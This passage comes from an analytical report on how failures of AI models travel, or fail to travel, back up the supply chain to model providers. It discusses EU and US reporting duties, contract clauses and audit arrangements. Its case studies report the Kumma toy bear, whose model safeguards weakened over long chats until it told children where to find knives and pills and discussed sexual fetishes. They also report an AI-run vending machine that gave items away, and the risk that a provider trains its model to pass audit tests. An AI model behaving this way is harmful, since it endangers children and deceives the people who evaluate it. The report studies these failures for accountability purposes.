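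By September 2028, the fine-tuner can't lawfully supply the medical model for a high-risk system without a written agreement. A careful integrator would ask for test results for each symptom, notice before any change of base model, and time to test the new version while the old one is still running. It would also ask the fine-tuner to pass on whatever the model provider discloses. Paragraph 4 doesn't list any of these, so the integrator would have to show that it needs them to comply.

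The hospital has no rights under Article 53 or paragraph 4. It depends on the instructions for use that the integrator must supply with a high-risk system. These instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, but they won't mention a flaw if the integrator never learned of it.

### How much should integrators know?

Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into practical questions for a company building a hiring tool. They produced 94 requirements and 488 questions. The company can answer some of the questions with its own experiments, such as altering details in a CV and checking whether the score changes. Other answers depend on what the model provider discloses, such as the assumptions behind the model's design. The researchers conclude that the gaps in integrators' information largely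 remain, even under the Code.

The study draws its conclusion from reading the rules, not from asking providers for documents and recording the replies, so it doesn't show how often integrators fail to get what they need. It also gives little attention to the Code's right to ask questions, which could close some of the gaps if providers answer honestly. But the study is right about the basic imbalance. The integrator must show that its system complies, while the Act sends the fuller account of the model to authorities that aren't building anything with it.

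Laboratories have good reason to withhold some of that account from integrators. Integrators can also be competitors, as Cursor is to Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas regulators don't compete with the laboratory and have to keep its secrets. This justifies withholding the training method and the reasons for design choices, but not known flaws, which reveal little about either.

Providers can also object that their test results may mislead integrators. A base model's score on medical questions may not apply to a version with further training and different instructions, and a small integrator might rely on the score instead of running its own tests. Providers can reduce this danger by explaining exactly what they tested. They can also reasonably object to the work of answering thousands of individual requests, but publishing a list of confirmed failures would avoid much of it.

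Even generous disclosure won't be enough for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Documentation of only the improved results from Anthropic's offices would have been accurate but of little use to the newspaper.

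Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between companies in the chain, and that disclosure by providers doesn't solve the problem of divided responsibility. A triage agent that also ordered blood tests and moved patients between queues could fail in ways that depended on one hospital's software and staff. The model provider couldn't warn anyone about those failures until someone downstream reported them.

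## Whether failures are reported back to the model provider

A model provider can't fix a flaw it has never heard about. In the triage case, the hospital would have to report the patient's injury to the integrator, the integrator to the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner to the laboratory that trained the base model. Any of the three may have a reason to keep quiet. No general law in the European Union or the United States appears to require an integrator to tell its model provider about a failure, so providers depend on complaints, their own monitoring, and outsiders who test products and publish what they find.

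### From the nurse to the laboratory

Patients suffer from the flaw first but can't easily recognise it. They know they waited for hours and got worse, but nobody told them that software ranked the queue, so they will probably blame the staff or the crowded waiting room.

A nurse has a better chance of noticing the failure, but one who sees a man with chest pain near the bottom of the list will move him up and get on with the shift. Because he isn't harmed, no one files a report, even though the near miss is as informative about the flaw as an injury would be.

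If a patient is harmed, the hospital may investigate, and a frank written account could later help the patient's lawyers. Some legal systems keep internal safety reviews out of court to encourage honesty, but managers may then hesitate to send a review to a software company for fear of losing that protection.

The integrator often has an easy workaround. It can add a rule that sends every patient with those symptoms straight to a nurse, then close the hospital's complaint. This makes its own customers safer, but the other 39 integrators don't learn of the fault. To tell the fine-tuner, the integrator would have to reproduce the fault, remove the patients' details and check what its confidentiality clauses allow, even though it has already solved its own problem.

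The fine-tuner may not know whether the base model or its own medical training caused the fault. If it built its model on Google's Gemini API, whose terms ban clinical use, reporting the fault would also mean admitting a breach of contract. If the provider responded by cutting off access, every hospital's assistant could stop working on the same day.

Small losses at each step multiply. Let *n* be the number of serious errors a day, *q* the share that somebody at the hospital notices, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the shares that the hospital, the integrator and the fine-tuner pass on. The number of reports that reach the provider each day is:

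*r* = *n* × *q* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

The 2,000 hospitals in the earlier example produce 40 serious errors a day. Suppose staff notice one in five. If each organisation in the chain passes on half of the errors it learns of, the provider gets one report a day, which is probably enough to reveal a pattern. If each passes on a tenth, the provider gets about three a year, and a support desk could easily treat them as unrelated. These shares are invented, but they show why modest reluctance at every link can do as much damage as a complete block at one.

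### What a provider can see for itself

A provider that serves its model over the internet handles every request, so it might be able to find faults without anyone reporting them. OpenAI told the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, that it monitors its services for breaches of its policies (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). OpenAI also gives its customers tools for detecting harmful content.

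Monitoring of this kind looks for forbidden material. In principle it can catch a product that discusses sex with a child, because the words themselves are a warning sign. But a triage error looks like any other ranking. "Stomach pain, low priority" is the right answer for most patients and a disastrous one for a few. To tell these cases apart, the provider would need the hospital's record of what happened to the patient afterwards, which it doesn't have.

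Privacy controls further limit what the provider can learn about failures. AI companies commonly keep business customers' requests for a short period, often 30 days, to investigate abuse. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the request nor the answer, apart from any exceptions in the agreement. Automated checks can still run while the model is working, but the provider cannot later read what the model produced for a particular patient.

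Hospitals have good reason to want zero-retention arrangements, because a provider can't leak, sell or hand over medical details that it no longer has. In 2025 a court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention arrangements.

The drawback is that somebody else has to keep the evidence. The hospital or the integrator could store each request and answer on its own systems, along with the time and the model version. To report a training flaw, they would not need to send a real patient's details upstream, because an invented patient with the same symptoms should trigger the same mistake. That doesn't work for a serving flaw, where the original record, or at least its exact time, is nearly essential.

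### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's problems in the summer of 2025 are a good example of how a serving flaw comes to light. Three separate faults made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) together give most of the details:

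| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to the wrong servers | Worse answers, for 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| A bad configuration corrupted the output of some servers | Odd characters or broken code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips, disturbed the choice of words | Poor answers more often than normal | Mainly Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

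Anthropic's own checks missed these faults at first. The company identified them only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. By late August, developers were posting examples of bad code on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to save money. The company denied this and thanked users for the "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs.

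Information did reach Anthropic here, but slowly. The routing fault began on 5 August and became more common from 29 August, about when the complaints became hard to ignore. For its first three weeks it seems to have been too rare for users to distinguish from ordinary bad luck. The complaints also didn't point to a single cause, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

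Anthropic's privacy controls appear to have made users' complaints harder to trace. InfoQ reports that the company promised new tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing users' privacy, which suggests the existing controls had got in the way. It is unclear how many days of delay this caused. Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring. The programmer Mike Hearn was unimpressed by the emphasis on broad evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, which a narrow test might have caught before any user did, but less fair for the routing fault, which arose from how a large system behaved under real traffic.

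Claude's most vocal users were also unusually likely to notice faults. A programmer sees at once that code doesn't run, knows which model wrote it and readily complains online. A nurse using a triage assistant built on the same model would have seen a plausible list of patients, with no obvious sign of a fault. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that the faults in Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. A hospital that triages 100 patients a day would have seen about 235 people in that time.

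Anthropic used its incident log to tell customers which models were at fault and when, but it did not identify the affected requests. A careful integrator could have used the dates to review its stored answers. The hospital could have done the same only if it knew that its assistant ran on Claude and if it had someone reading Anthropic's log, despite having no contract with Anthropic.

### Kumma the teddy bear

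The best-documented case of a model provider learning about a failure in another company's product involves Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear had a speaker inside and held conversations over the internet. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose other models through a web page. FoloToy was the integrator, OpenAI was the model provider, and the child was the person affected.

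Murray and colleagues, rather than either company, found the fault. They bought Kumma and three other AI toys for PIRG's annual safety report and questioned them as a child might. In its default setting, Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised the child to ask an adult. It usually deflected questions about sex early in a conversation, but in longer conversations its safeguards broke down, and it discussed sexual fetishes in detail and raised new ones itself. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), the researchers accepted that few children would ask a teddy bear about "kink", but they were surprised by Kumma's willingness to continue.

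Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI what it thought of companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025 and announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended the developer for violating its policies. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* reports that OpenAI disclosed the suspension when asked about PIRG's findings.

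OpenAI therefore acted quickly, within about a day of publication, but the timing suggests that it learned of the problem from PIRG and journalists, not from FoloToy or its own monitoring. It was already running automated checks to protect minors, and PIRG's test conversations contained the kind of language those checks are meant to find. OpenAI may have seen warning signs earlier and not acted on them, or the test conversations may have been too few to stand out among millions, but its public statements don't establish either explanation.

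FoloToy first agreed to withdraw Kumma and then suspended sales of all its products during a safety audit, Futurism reported. The audit took a week, and the bear was on sale again by late November. FoloToy stresses in *Building AI Toys for Families* that no regulator had ordered the pause. It says it tightened its content rules and applied them through its own cloud system, where users can't change them. When PIRG tried the same questions in December, Kumma deflected them. R.J. Cross, who had led the testing, called this "kind of the bare minimum" in Mashable's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026).

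Families who already owned a bear probably got the new safeguards automatically, since FoloToy made the changes on its servers. This is an advantage over recalling a toy with a choking hazard, which owners have to return. But in its account, FoloToy mentions no refunds and no warning to parents whose children might already have had such a conversation.

### Which layer failed?

PIRG's test results suggest that FoloToy's safeguards were the weak point in Kumma, although most news coverage focused on OpenAI. The bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers had switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, so two unrelated models gave dangerous answers inside the same toy. Curio's toy rocket, which may also have used OpenAI's technology, refused most of the same questions.

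GPT-4o was not obviously defective either. OpenAI had built it for adults and older teenagers, and a model that can explain sexual topics to an adult is working as intended. The strongest criticism of OpenAI is that it let a toy company put the model in a teddy bear at all, when its own rules barred children under 13 from using its chatbot. Suspending the developer fits that view, since a flaw in the base model would have remained in every other product that used it.

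Part of the failure may have come from the model. Chatbots have a known problem with safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on, and OpenAI would have been better placed than FoloToy to study it. OpenAI's statements to the press addressed the breach of its policies but did not mention any change to GPT-4o or any warning to other toy makers.

The suspension may also make other integrators afraid to report faults. FoloToy lost its default model after an outsider reported the problem, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI punishes companies that report themselves. But a toy maker that found the same problem in its own tests might well conclude that it was safer to add a filter and say nothing. Providers could reduce that fear by promising not to suspend a customer who reports a fault promptly and stops the harm.

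### A suspension that nobody outside could check

After the suspension, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now ran on Coze, a platform from the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. But FoloToy's web page soon listed two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Landymore therefore concluded in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the suspension seemed to be over. The headline was too confident, because OpenAI told Mashable in January 2026 that it had not reversed the suspension, though it didn't explain why its models were still listed.

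They were still there when PIRG published another report in March. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes three possibilities consistent with OpenAI's denial: FoloToy was making a false claim, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models OpenAI gives away. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller. OpenAI could in principle use its own records to investigate every possibility except the free models, while a parent could investigate none of them.

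PIRG tested how easy it was to open a new account. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each. A few questions at sign-up would give the provider a list of companies to contact when one toy goes wrong, though they wouldn't stop a dishonest developer. Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

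Even a provider that wants to follow up a complaint may not recognise the customer. PIRG also criticised a toy from Alilo. Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from its internet domain, and was looking into whether the company was reaching its models some other way. This is an example of the accountability horizon from the provider's side, since OpenAI received the complaint but couldn't match it to an account.

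Alilo's toys came up again in November 2026, a year after the Kumma report, when PIRG published tests of seven AI toys. Two of them, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safeguards also weakened as conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The results don't show which company's model either toy used, but they show that a widely reported failure in one product had not led all other toy makers to fix the same failure in their own.

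Shops reacted faster than model providers. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the two toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). On 3 December, Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) reported that Amazon was removing many more and would screen new ones. A retailer can't repair a model, but it can see many brands at once and stop the sales.

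Politicians have mostly written to the toy makers too. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists six companies that received a letter about their safeguards, including FoloToy, none of them a general model provider. In California, however, a state senator wrote to both OpenAI and its partner Mattel, and proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots (California State Senate, 2026).

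OpenAI's licensees may not publicly disclose that they use its technology without "express prior written permission in each instance", Mashable reports, although another policy lets developers name the specific model they use. Cross objects that without knowing which model a toy uses, she can't easily connect problems in different toys that share one. Aaron Davis, a lawyer who reviewed the terms for Mashable, thinks OpenAI wants to avoid lawsuits. A more innocent explanation is that it doesn't want unknown companies trading on its name, but it could prevent that by banning false claims of endorsement and still let a toy maker print the model's name on the box.

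### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require more reports than any of these companies made voluntarily, but mostly to the next company up the chain or to an authority. The table shows how these duties apply to the triage case, leaving aside special rules for medical devices.

| Who | What triggers the duty | Who must hear | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (Article 26(5)) | A serious incident | The integrator first, then the authority | 2 December 2027 |
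| Integrator (Article 72) | Continuous monitoring after sale | No one, unless the monitoring reveals an incident or a danger | In effect, 2 December 2027 |
| Integrator (Article 73) | A serious incident with a likely link to the assistant | The national authority | In effect, 2 December 2027 |
| Fine-tuner | No specific duty, unless it becomes a provider of a model with systemic risk | No one | |
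| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

A serious incident includes a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The word "indirectly" matters for triage because the software affects patients through a nurse's decisions. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 likewise treats harm as indirect when an AI tool misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

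Article 26(5) also applies before anyone is hurt. If the hospital has reason to believe that the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and inform both the integrator and the authority. This could lead to reports of some near misses that nurses now correct without comment, but only if managers hear about them.

The integrator has a more demanding duty to monitor, as it must actively collect and analyse data on how the assistant performs throughout its life, including data from hospitals. An integrator that does this well could notice the same symptom causing trouble in several places. The integrator must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 if someone has died. It may send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't need to know which layer failed before contacting the authority.

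Articles 72 and 73 of the Act were due to apply from August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the July amendments postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules apply, the integrator probably has nothing to report under Article 73. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, its manufacturer already has to report serious injuries under medical device law, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

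None of these provisions expressly requires the integrator to tell the fine-tuner or the model provider about the failure. The integrator must investigate the incident and correct the product, and it may need a supplier's help to do so. It can also promise to report failures to its supplier as part of the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. But an integrator that reports to the authority, adds its chest-pain rule and never contacts the fine-tuner seems to have done what the Act requires.

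Word of a failure could still reach the provider through regulators. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. If the AI Office noticed that incidents in Spain, Poland and Denmark all involved products built on one base model, it could question the provider. It would be the only place in the system where someone could combine cases from many integrators. However, this route depends on the reports naming the base model, and nothing in the Act clearly obliges the Commission to pass a report on to the provider.

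The reporting route is shorter when the AI Office supervises the product as well as the model. The July amendments extended that arrangement from cases where one company provides both to cases where separate companies in the same group do. But the European Parliament and Council left other companies' use of those products under national supervision. A hospital using a model provider's own triage product would therefore answer to a national authority and the provider to the AI Office, and the two authorities would have to share information.

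Article 55 applies directly to model providers, but only those whose models pose systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories should look for incidents in news reports, social media, research and incident databases, and tell integrators and users how to report one. They should send a first report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that their model may have been involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health.

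This requires the provider to offer a way to report incidents, but nobody has to use it. It also ties the duty to what the provider knows, so a provider that receives few complaints will have few incidents to report. The Code's requirement to search public sources partly corrects for that and would have picked up a case like Kumma, but it would be much less useful for a series of injuries that hospitals settled privately.

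Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's arrangements suit AI agents, partly because regulators check on agents only intermittently and may lack the expertise and money to step in quickly. The same weakness applies to a triage assistant whose base model changes every few months, because the provider may have withdrawn the version that caused an injury by the time an authority has read the first report.

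### California and New York

American states have passed reporting laws for the largest AI developers, but these are meant for much more extreme events. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, so in theory an integrator or a nurse could do so.

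The law wouldn't cover the triage patient's injury. It covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must also involve particular kinds of danger, such as help with building weapons. A base model that harmed one patient a day in each of 40 hospitals could injure thousands without meeting that definition.

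New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline than California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline is useful after a model theft or a cyberattack, when other people may be able to limit the damage. Like California's law, the act requires reports from the upstream developer but not from integrators.

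An older American rule fits the triage case better. When a medical device may have contributed to a death, a hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer. If the triage assistant is legally a device, which depends on how it works and what its maker claims for it, the hospital must already report these events to the integrator. The integrator then decides whether to involve its suppliers.

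### Getting one report to everyone who needs it

The software industry's private warnings about security flaws offer a precedent. When many products share a faulty component, a coordinating body can warn all the affected companies, and the person who reports the flaw needs no contract with them. A public numbering system called CVE then gives the flaw a single identifier, which any company can use to check whether its products contain it.

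A hospital or integrator could report the triage flaw the same way. It would send a coordinator the model's name and version, a description of the error, and a set of invented patient cases that reproduce it. The coordinator would forward the report to the provider and to every integrator registered as using that model, so forty integrators wouldn't each have to discover the flaw themselves. The report would protect patients' privacy because it would contain none of their data.

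AI flaws are in some respects harder to report and fix than security holes. A model may rank a patient wrongly in three attempts out of ten, so the report has to give an error rate and explain how the tester measured it. The provider may not be able to issue a small patch, only a new version that handles chest pain better and something else worse. Testers also need some assurance that the provider won't close their accounts or sue them for probing its model. The largest obstacle is probably that many integrators don't know, or won't reveal, which base model they use. A warning about a named model doesn't help a company that doesn't know it uses that model.

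It is hard to judge how much such a system would help, because nobody appears to have published figures on how many failures in AI products reach the model provider, or how many of those reports lead to a fix. Anthropic's faults and FoloToy's bear can't stand in for those figures, because both became known through loud public complaints and so don't represent the failures that matter most in a hospital. Providers could publish how many reports they receive from integrators each year, how quickly they answer, and what share of the reports lead to a change in the model. They probably have most of these numbers already, and releasing the totals would reveal nothing about any one customer.

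## Contract terms and rules that carry duties along the whole chain

A hospital that wants earlier warning of flaws than the law guarantees can ask for it in its contract. But that contract binds only the integrator, which would need a matching promise from the fine-tuner, which in turn would need one from the model provider. Banks and governments can sometimes insist on such promises, but most integrators can't. As a result, the terms that reach furthest up the chain have mostly come from regulators and public buyers.

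### Flow-down clauses

A flow-down clause makes a company impose the same duty on the next company in the chain. Suppose the hospital wants ten days' notice of any change to the base model. The integrator promises to give that notice and to require the same two promises from its own supplier. The duty can then reach the model provider even though the provider and the hospital never deal with each other.

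American hospitals already depend on clauses like this to protect patients' records. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a company that handles records for a hospital must sign an agreement to protect them and must hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. If the triage assistant sends symptoms to a model over the internet, these agreements should extend up to the model provider, and the large providers offer them. A provider that leaks the records must tell its customer, which tells the next company, and so on until the news reaches the hospital. EU data protection law creates a similar chain and also gives the hospital a say over new subcontractors, so a European hospital can often find the model provider on a list of companies that handle its data.

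These privacy agreements cover data, not the quality of answers. The hospital should hear about it if the provider leaks the fact that a patient had chest pain, but the agreements don't require anyone to report that the model ranked the chest pain too low. They also don't apply to a laboratory when the fine-tuner runs the laboratory's weights on the fine-tuner's own computers, because the laboratory never receives any records. Still, they show that a duty can pass through several contracts when the law makes everyone accept it.

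Unless a law carries duties along the whole chain, they tend to stop at the integrator. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls companies that build on someone else's model the "squeezed middle", because their customers demand protection that the model provider won't give them. An integrator in this position can refuse the hospital's terms and perhaps lose the sale, or accept them and bear the risk itself.

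Enforcement is also weak. If the fine-tuner withholds a warning, the hospital can normally claim only against the integrator, and must show the loss this caused. Delays also add up. If three companies each have ten days to pass on a warning, the hospital may wait a month for it.

### Direct rights for the hospital

The companies could instead give the hospital rights against the model provider. The English construction industry has long used collateral warranties for a similar purpose. The tenant of a new office has no contract with the architect, so the architect often signs a collateral warranty, a short separate contract promising the tenant that the design was done with care. A model provider could sign one promising the hospital that it will keep its logs after a serious incident, answer questions about the incident, and give warning of confirmed dangerous flaws.

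In England the provider wouldn't need a separate document, because under the 1999 Act on third-party rights its contract with the fine-tuner could give these rights to "hospitals using products built on the model" without naming any of them. In California, an express statement that the promise exists to benefit hospitals would do much to satisfy the *Goonewardene* test.

Providers have a practical reason to resist, because once a hospital has relied on its right, the 1999 Act generally stops the two companies from changing that right without the hospital's consent, unless their contract says otherwise. A provider that updates its terms every few months would want to reserve the power to change them, and a hospital would then need to check how much the promise is still worth. A right to information is much easier to grant than a right to damages, since it doesn't expose the provider to thousands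 of claims from strangers.

### Warning before a model changes

A clause requiring notice of a model change is useful only if it also lets customers test the new version while the old one is still running. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology writer Law Zava (2026) gives the recent example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later.

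That is reasonable notice for a company that uses the model directly, but each company in a chain uses up part of it. If the fine-tuner needs 30 days to repeat its medical training on the replacement and the integrator needs 20 days to test the result, the hospital has 11 days left. A provider that finds a dangerous fault shouldn't wait two months to correct it, so a sensible clause would allow emergency fixes at once and require an immediate explanation.

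### Audit reports instead of inspections

If 2,000 hospitals each inspected the model provider, the inspections would take up most of its staff's time. Cloud companies avoid this by paying an independent auditor to examine them, usually once a year, and giving every customer the same report. Customers can also jointly appoint and pay for one auditor.

The usual audit reports cover security and reliability. An auditor could also test a model's answers on invented patient cases chosen by the hospitals, which would cost far less than having 40 integrators each run their own tests. The report would describe only one version of the model, so the contract should require the auditor to repeat the tests after each major update. Hospitals should also keep some cases secret, or the provider may train its model to pass the tests.

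### Terms for the triage chain

The table sketches what a hospital might ask for if every company in the chain had to agree.

| Term | Who would resist most | Why | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier names the base model and its version, and the hospital may know both | Integrator | It wants to switch models freely and hide its suppliers from rivals | The hospital keeps the name confidential, and the integrator may switch after giving notice |
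| The old and new versions run side by side for 30 days | Model provider | Old models occupy expensive chips | A shorter overlap for small updates |
| Everyone passes confirmed dangerous flaws up and down the chain within five working days | Fine-tuner | Its report could become evidence against it | A report is not an admission of fault, and no supplier may cut off a customer for making one |
| Someone keeps each request, answer and model version for a year | Hospital | Storage costs money and creates a privacy risk | The hospital keeps the records itself and shares them only after an incident |
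| The model provider answers the hospital's questions after a serious injury | Model provider | It would owe duties to strangers | Questions go through the integrator, with a fixed deadline |
| Every contract has the same liability cap for injuries | Model provider | It would pay far more than a year's fees | A higher price, or a cap tied to available insurance |

The last term would change the provider's incentives most. In the earlier example, the caps fell from $150,000 to $24,000 up the chain. If each contract had a $500,000 cap for injuries and every claim succeeded, the hospital would bear $400,000 of the $900,000 loss and the provider would bear $500,000. Preventing five such cases a year would save the provider $2.5 million, so the $2 million fix would pay for itself within a year.

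The third term is probably the best value because it costs little, doesn't require anyone to predict how hospitals will use the model, and would have ensured that the other 39 integrators learned of the fault. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company confirmed a flaw, so a reluctant supplier could keep an investigation open for months.

### Model contracts in Europe

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require written agreements between suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems, and companies could save time by starting from a standard text. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that the Act gives little detail on what these agreements should contain. According to Punzi and colleagues, the AI Office had still not published its voluntary terms in November 2026, about a year before the duty begins.

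The nearest official text is a set of model clauses for public buyers. The Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a network of procurement specialists, released a new version on 5 March 2025, with one template for high-risk systems and another for the rest, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. A public hospital could use the high-risk template to buy the triage assistant. Both templates are voluntary, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a notice that it isn't the Commission's official position.

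In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells writes that the revision added only a cross-reference to the AI Act to the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that the accompanying commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into a full contract. That is a serious weakness for a hospital whose main worry is accuracy. The clauses also bind only the public body and its direct supplier, so they don't reach the fine-tuner or the model provider unless the supplier obtains matching terms from them.

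SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private set from the Society for Computers and Law, covers more of the chain by including a clause on third-party suppliers to the company that provides the AI system. Sample clauses give a small integrator credible terms to propose to a large supplier, but the supplier can still decline to sign.

### What banks get from their suppliers

Banks have had more success, because their regulators don't let them outsource important work unless the supplier makes certain promises. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's rule SYSC 8.1.8 requires a firm to ensure that its supplier discloses "any development that may have a material impact" on the supplier's ability to do the work properly. The supplier must also cooperate with the regulator and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises.

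The rule binds only the bank. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a supplier that refuses these terms loses the bank's business, so technology companies wrote special terms for financial customers. Microsoft funded the research. This is the best evidence that a rule aimed at buyers can change what large suppliers offer.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. When a firm buys technology that supports a critical function, its contract with the supplier must provide for notice of significant developments, help with incidents, rights to inspect and audit, and a plan for leaving the supplier. Firms may use pooled audits and independent reports, but they can't rely on those reports alone indefinitely.

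When a subcontractor supports a critical function, DORA also requires the contract to secure the same access and audit rights against the subcontractor as against the supplier. European supervisors wanted firms to monitor the whole chain, but the Commission removed the article requiring this from the detailed rules because it went beyond the supervisors' legal mandate.

Regulators can also supervise important suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU designated 19 technology companies as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain has a similar regime, and Reed and colleagues expected it to cover major AI providers by the end of 2026. Both regimes are meant to keep the financial system running, so they are better suited to dealing with an outage at a model provider than with unnoticed errors in how a model assesses one kind of borrower.

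Reed and colleagues doubt that contracts will work as well for AI agents. Providers will resist promising anything about a system whose actions they can't predict, and customers can only write a question into a contract if they know to ask it. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on what firms should obtain from suppliers. Such guidance would make it harder for a supplier to justify a refusal, though it wouldn't oblige the supplier to provide anything. Health regulators could do the same for hospitals at very little cost.

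### The American government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the American government, has written a contract clause for products that use large language models. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, the GSA announced the final text on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The GSA adopted it as a temporary departure from its existing rules, with formal rulemaking to follow.

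Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, reported that the June draft would have required its duties to flow down the whole supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those outside the main contract. The final clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this change, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

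Nvidia's principle makes sense for privacy, the clause's main purpose, but much less sense for flaws. Suppose a veterans' hospital buys the triage assistant through a GSA contract, and the assistant has a fault caused by the laboratory's training of the base model. If the base model runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory handles patients' data, so the clause should apply to it. If the fine-tuner downloaded the same model, the clause does not cover the laboratory, even though its training still caused the fault.

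The terms on model changes are more useful. Zava describes them in detail:

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It replaces or retires a model | Make reasonable efforts to run the new version alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version |
| It identifies a change that seriously harms accuracy or weakens safeguards | Tell the government within seven days |
| Another company retires the underlying model | Pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available |
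| The government wants to test the system | Make best efforts to let it run its own tests on the product as its staff use it |

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so an integrator that never tests the updates it receives may never have anything to report. The government's right to run its own tests partly makes up for this, if hospital staff have time to write them.

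The contractor must also report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can stop using the model at any time. But if it ends a contract for cause, Will reports, it can recover decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value, which would be $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

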